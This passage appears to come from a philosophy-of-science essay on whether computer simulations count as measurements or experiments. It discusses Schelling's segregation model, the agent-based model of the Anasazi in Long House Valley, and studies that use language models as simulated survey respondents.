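which is 13 per cent too low, because the bob swings out to 60 degrees. The stopwatch and the bob are the same in both cases, so the model makes all the difference. Morrison concludes that models work as measuring instruments. Since a simulation does the same work as these models, its output can have the same standing as a measurement.

In *Is computer simulation changing the face of experimentation?*, Giere (2009) accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. An experiment interacts causally with its target, so it can make scientists more or less confident that a model fits that target. Running a computer simulation involves no such interaction, so it gives them no further reason to think that the model fits. If the student took her pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the bob would take 5.3 seconds to swing across and back,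 but her program would still give 2.153 seconds until she entered a different value for g.

Massimi and Bhimji defend Morrison's view that simulations can be on a par with experiments, though they do not accept the stronger claim that the Higgs discovery was "logically and causally dependent on simulation". They distinguish three ways in which experimenters interact causally with a target:

- They calibrate a quantity against observed data, as when they test a spectrometer on the known colours of hydrogen.
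- They track how one quantity affects another, as James Joule did when he turned paddles in water and measured how much it warmed.
- They infer a new entity as the best explanation of a signal against a background they understand, as Carl Anderson did when he discovered the positron from a photograph of particle tracks.

Massimi and Bhimji argue that the simulations in the Higgs search meet all three descriptions, but concede that none of the three includes the physical contact between apparatus and target that Giere had in mind. They reply that such contact is neither sufficient nor necessary for measuring. Someone who pushes a coffee cup across a table interacts with it without measuring anything, so contact is not sufficient, but Giere only needs it to be necessary. To show that it is not necessary, they cite a mathematical explanation of why a double pendulum has exactly four equilibrium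 positions, which does not mention the forces on the bobs. The example shows that one can explain something about pendulums without tracing causes, but not that one can find out which position a particular pendulum is in without observing it.

Giere therefore has the stronger argument about simulations on their own. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from how physicists use simulation at the LHC. It sets out seven conditions that a simulation must meet before it can replace an experiment, but still rejects the claim that simulation and measurement are on a par. Morrison is right about measurements that include a simulation, because physicists need a model to get a mass of 126 GeV from the detector pulses. The student makes a measurement of this kind when she uses her program to find g, and it works because the stopwatch reading came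 from the real bob.

### Which results depend on the target

Arnold counts a method that combines measurement with simulation as empirical if its result is about the system that the data came from, in its state at the time of the measurement. By this rule, someone who weighs a piece of metal, measures its volume and calculates its density has measured the density. A magnetic resonance scan is also a measurement, even though the image requires heavy computing, because it shows the tissue that produced the signals. Someone who computes tomorrow's temperature and humidity from today's, however, has made a prediction.

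The rule can be compared with a simple test, which is to ask whether the result would have been different if the target had been different:

| Result | Source of the data | Would a change in the target alter the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis temperature in the town with a thermometer | A reading there and a forecast | Yes, by 0.8 degrees for each degree |
| Reanalysis temperature in the town without one | Readings elsewhere and a forecast | Only if the change also affected readings elsewhere |
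| Tomorrow's temperature | Today's readings | No, if something unforeseen changes the weather overnight |
| Mass of the new particle | Pulses from its decay products | Yes |
| Expected number of Higgs events (5.3) | Theory and earlier measurements | No, it would be 5.3 even if the particle did not exist |

The rule and the test mostly agree, but some cases are difficult for Arnold. Parker and Lusk both discuss computing the planets' past positions from their present ones. Arnold's condition about time excludes this, although the past positions helped to cause the present ones, just as the tissue caused the signals in the scanner. Elsewhere Arnold relies on causation instead of time. Morgan described simulations that compute a bone's strength from measurements of its structure, and Arnold classifies them as simulations because the strength did not cause the structure. The causal version is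 the better rule because it explains why we can learn about a target from a result, and it would also admit the planetary case.

The temperature value for the town without a thermometer is harder to classify, because its status depends on what counts as the system. A reanalysis of the atmosphere as a whole is empirical, because it uses readings from that atmosphere. But none of those readings came from the air over the town, and the value there may come almost entirely from the model. Climate scientists who test a climate model against reanalysis values from a region with few instruments are therefore partly comparing one model with another.

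## Simulations built without an established theory

Most of the simulations philosophers discuss start from laws that scientists already trust, such as those for fluids or gravity. Scientists have no comparable laws for how families choose where to live or why villages die out. Social scientists who simulate these things usually write rules for individual behavior that seem plausible and see what follows. On the argument view, the results can be no better supported than the rules, so it is unclear what anyone learns from the simulations.

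### Segregation on a small board

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, studied how individual choices about neighbours add up. In the version described by Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, an agent is content if at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares are its own colour. Otherwise it moves to an empty square where this is true. A board of 16 squares, with six red agents (R), six blue ones (B) and four empty squares, is large enough to show the effect:

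```
 Start          After four moves

R B R .          R R R B
B R . B          R R . B
R . B R          R . B B
. B R B          . B . B
```

At the start, ten of the twelve agents are discontent. On average, a third of an agent's neighbours share its colour. One possible sequence of moves is:

1. The blue agent in the top row has one blue neighbour out of four. It moves to the top right corner, where one of its two neighbours is blue.
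2. The red agent at the right end of the third row also has one neighbour of its own colour out of four. It takes the square the blue agent left, where three out of four are red.
3. The blue agent at the left end of the second row now has four red neighbours and no blue ones. It takes the square the red agent left.
4. The red agent in the bottom row now has four blue neighbours, and moves to the empty square at the left end of the second row.

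Every agent is then content, and the average share of same-coloured neighbours has risen from 33 to 80 per cent, although no agent required more than half of its neighbours to share its colour. Other sequences would end differently, but Clark and Fossett report that Schelling's own simulations invariably led to complete segregation.

The agents' preferences do not require separation. On a large board, ignoring the edges, a chequered pattern gives every agent four neighbours of each colour, so everyone is content. But if one agent leaves, the four nearest agents of its colour have only three like neighbours out of seven, so they want to leave too, and small disturbances like this break up mixed patterns.

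Schelling concluded that observers usually cannot infer individual motives from the patterns a group forms. Segregation in a city does not prove that its residents are strongly prejudiced or, by the same reasoning, that their preferences are mild.

### Axelrod's argument for a third way

Robert Axelrod bases his case for calling simulation a third way of doing science on models like Schelling's. In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (2005), he contrasts simulation with deduction, which proves what follows from a set of axioms, and with induction, which finds patterns in data such as opinion surveys. A simulation starts from explicit assumptions, as deduction does, but it generates data instead of proving theorems. The researcher searches these data for patterns, as in induction, but they come from the program's rules rather than from measuring the world.

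Axelrod thinks social scientists often assume that people are perfectly rational because this makes deduction possible, not because they find it realistic. People who learn by trial and error are much harder to reason about with pencil and paper, especially when many of them affect one another. In such cases, simulation is often the only practical way to find out what the assumptions imply.

Writing a program also forces researchers to state exactly what they assume. In Axelrod's one-sentence summary of Schelling's model, families move if more than a third of their neighbours are different. These families want a neighbourhood that is at least two thirds their own kind, which makes the segregation much less surprising than it is under Schelling's more tolerant rule. A reader could easily confuse the two rules in a sentence, but a programmer would have to write one or the other.

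The inductive part of the argument is sound. Because one run may be unusual, Axelrod recommends several dozen with different random numbers. If they all end in segregation, the researcher can be fairly confident that segregation is typical of the model, just as software testers can learn about a program from a random sample of inputs. But this is an inference from some runs to other runs, so adding more runs would not make it evidence about Chicago.

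Arnold, who rejects the idea that simulation is a third way of doing science alongside theory and experiment, says simulations can test whether a hypothesis is consistent with a background theory. Without such a theory, they cannot do even that. He also says a simulation run only to study its own model has no target system. Axelrod comes close to agreeing when he calls simulation a way of doing thought experiments. Axelrod's argument accurately describes how researchers work without an established theory, but it does not identify a third source of knowledge.

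### Growing a pattern in order to explain it

Joshua Epstein, one of the creators of Sugarscape, thinks such models can also explain real societies. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, sets this standard: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern means producing it in an agent-based model from the agents' own rules. By this standard, an economist who proves that certain prices would be stable may have explained why they last, but not how buyers and sellers arrived at them.

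Like Beisbart and Norton, Epstein accepts that even a run with computer-generated random numbers is a deduction. He also treats growing a pattern as necessary but not sufficient for explaining it. Rules that produce the pattern are only a "candidate explanation". For example, a well-known mathematical procedure draws a convincing fern, but it draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow.

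Even as a necessary condition, the standard is too strong for some patterns. If a government decides by law which group may live where, the law explains the segregation, and nobody needs to grow the pattern from individual choices. Epstein's agents start with no central authority over them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation in America began.

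### A simulated valley in Arizona

Epstein and his colleagues tested one of their models against an unusually good record. Ancestral Pueblo farmers, whom archaeologists called the Kayenta Anasazi, lived in Long House Valley in Arizona until they abandoned it around 1300. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year. Their agents were households of five, and each person needed 160 kilograms of maize a year. A household that expected to run short moved to the nearest free plot that could feed it, or left the valley if there was none.

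An earlier version had produced far too many households. The team therefore let eight numbers vary, including the average harvest and the ages at which households died out, and searched for the values that best matched the archaeologists' household counts from 800 to 1350. In the best run the population rose and fell much as the real one had, though it was too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high just after 1100. The simulated valley still had a reduced population after 1300, when the real one was empty. Axtell and colleagues suggested that social reasons, or perhaps disease, had contributed to the final departure. They also said their account "goes a long way toward explaining" the valley's history.

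Janssen (2009) later rebuilt the model in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* and compared it with a much simpler estimate, in which the population always equals the number of households the land can feed. The agents' behaviour improved the fit only modestly. Most of the fit came from two parameters that adjust how many households the land can feed. One of them scales the harvest. Without this scaling, an ordinary hectare in the north of the valley yields 821 kilograms in a normal year, just above the 800 a household needs. The best fit multiplies harvests by 0.56, which reduces the yield to 460 kilograms, so only unusually good plots can support a household.

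Other rules for choosing a plot fit the record about as well. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, had a computer build rules from factors such as soil quality, distance and the presence of neighbours. Twenty searches produced 15 different rules, with error scores between 687 and 755. The best published score for the original nearest-plot rule was 733.6. One new rule, which favoured moving to a different zone of the valley, was the best result in four of the searches, with scores from 715 to 753. Scores therefore varied not much more between rules than between searches that found the same rule. In a further test with 100 runs per rule, three rules that favoured good soil fitted significantly better than the original. The record is therefore evidence against the nearest-plot rule, but it does not show which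 other rule the farmers followed.

Epstein foresaw that different rules might fit equally well and proposed choosing between them through experiments on people. His later paper *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) recommends searches that start from the pattern and evolve agents that can produce it. These searches find more candidates, but researchers still need other evidence to choose among them.

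In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, Grüne-Yanoff doubts that researchers can get this evidence for the valley. He contrasts the model with simulations of car crashes, which explain a dent because they use well-confirmed laws of motion and measured properties of the car. Nobody can watch the Ancestral Pueblo farmers, and they left no written record of how they made decisions. Studies of other farming societies may not apply, since they differ widely in how much their members share and cooperate. The model also applies the same rules during first settlement, crowding, slow decline and final collapse, although people may behave differently in each period.

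Grüne-Yanoff adds that if experiments did cover all these conditions, they would already contain everything interesting and the simulation would be unnecessary. This goes too far, because even someone who knew how a household reacts to drought, crowding or a neighbour's departure would still have to work out how hundreds of households would fare together over 500 years.

The difficulty comes from the lack of evidence for the rules, not from using agents. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) also warn that reproducing an observation does not show which mechanism caused it. But they think well of agent-based models of the fibres and motor proteins inside cells. These models contain hundreds of thousands of parts but few adjustable parameters, which biologists can often measure separately in experiments on single molecules.

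### What it is worth to show that something is possible

Schelling's model refutes the general claim that strong segregation requires strong prejudice by giving one counterexample, in which mild preferences produce strong segregation. The model's rules need not describe how anyone behaves, because the claim is about what mild preferences can lead to. Axelrod calls this use of simulation an existence proof. The simulated chain of masses, whose energy did not spread evenly among its modes of vibration, refuted a general belief about equations in the same way.

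Such a result is more useful if it does not depend on one arbitrary choice of rules. Casini and Dardashti, in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, argue that very simple models provide explanations when varying their assumptions shows which factor makes the result robust. Schelling's result is only partly robust. Deter and Sayama (2025), in *Behavioral and Topological Heterogeneities in Network Versions of Schelling's Segregation Model*, report that earlier studies found less segregation when agents differed in their preferences, but no significant effect from changing the network that connects them. *The Schelling model of segregation*, an online version of the model, shows that changing how households judge a new home can greatly alter the outcome.

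Grüne-Yanoff grants that artificial societies can show how the parts of a system might together produce its behaviour, but denies that this identifies the actual causes. To identify the causes of segregation, a researcher would need to find out what residents prefer, whether they can move, and what laws and lenders allow. Clark and Fossett make a start by taking people's actual preferences from surveys and using a simulation to show what those preferences would lead to.

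### Language models as simulated people

Some researchers now replace hand-written rules with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. They describe a person to the model and ask it to respond as that person would. The ambition to simulate people's responses is older than language models. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) mentions an early simulation of American presidential elections by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues.

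For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The team gave each transcript to the language model GPT-4o and had it answer questions in that person's place. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

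On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the simulated people gave the same answer as their originals about 69 per cent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers only 81 per cent of the time. The study's best-known result, 0.85, is the first figure divided by the second, not the share of answers that were right. When the model knew only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning, the score was 0.71, so the interviews made a real difference. The simulated people were worse at predicting how their originals would behave in economic games, in which people decide how to share or invest money.

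A simulation can be highly accurate about individuals and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 1,000 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and their simulated counterparts get 310 answers wrong, an individual accuracy of 69 per cent. If half the errors go in each direction, the simulated group also splits evenly. If every error turns a no into a yes, 81 per cent of the simulated group says yes.

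Simulations have done worse in other tests. Tianyi Peng, George Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, compared people with simulated versions of them in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the two sets of answers was only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. This correlation is not directly comparable with Park's 69 per cent, because a program that always gave the most common answer could match many people without distinguishing between any of them.

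Language models have a link to the world that Schelling's agents lack. People wrote most of the models' training text, so if people had held different opinions, much of that text would have been different, and so would the models' answers. Park's study adds a second link by basing each simulated person on an interview with a real one. Those answers have an empirical source by the test used for weather records, which is whether a change in the target would alter the result. For someone nobody interviewed, the model relies on what other people have written, so it is more like the forecast for the town without a thermometer.

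Training on human text is not enough to make a language model's answers reliable, because the people who wrote the text may differ from the people under study. A model may also have been trained on reports of a published experiment, and so repeat the result without being able to predict a new one. To test for this, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.85, and the predictions were about as good for experiments whose results had not been published when the model was trained. This is good evidence that the model had learned something general about how Americans answer such questions.

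Simulating a society is harder, because the simulated people also influence one another. In their review of this work, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many studies relied on someone's judgement that the simulated behaviour was believable, and that even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that the models were valid. They also argue that language models make it harder to find out what causes a pattern, because nobody can read the agents' rules. Researchers who use them give up the explicit assumptions that Axelrod valued, and could meet Epstein's standard by growing a pattern without knowing which rules produced it.

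To show that training on human text gives such a simulated society empirical support, researchers would need to record its predictions before observing a real group, and compare the spread of behaviour as well as the average. They would also need to compare it with simpler methods, as Janssen did for the valley, since a forecast based on last year's survey might do just as well. The most informative tests would use behaviour that changed after the model's training ended. If the simulated society missed the change until someone supplied new interviews, its earlier answers would have described how people behaved before the change.
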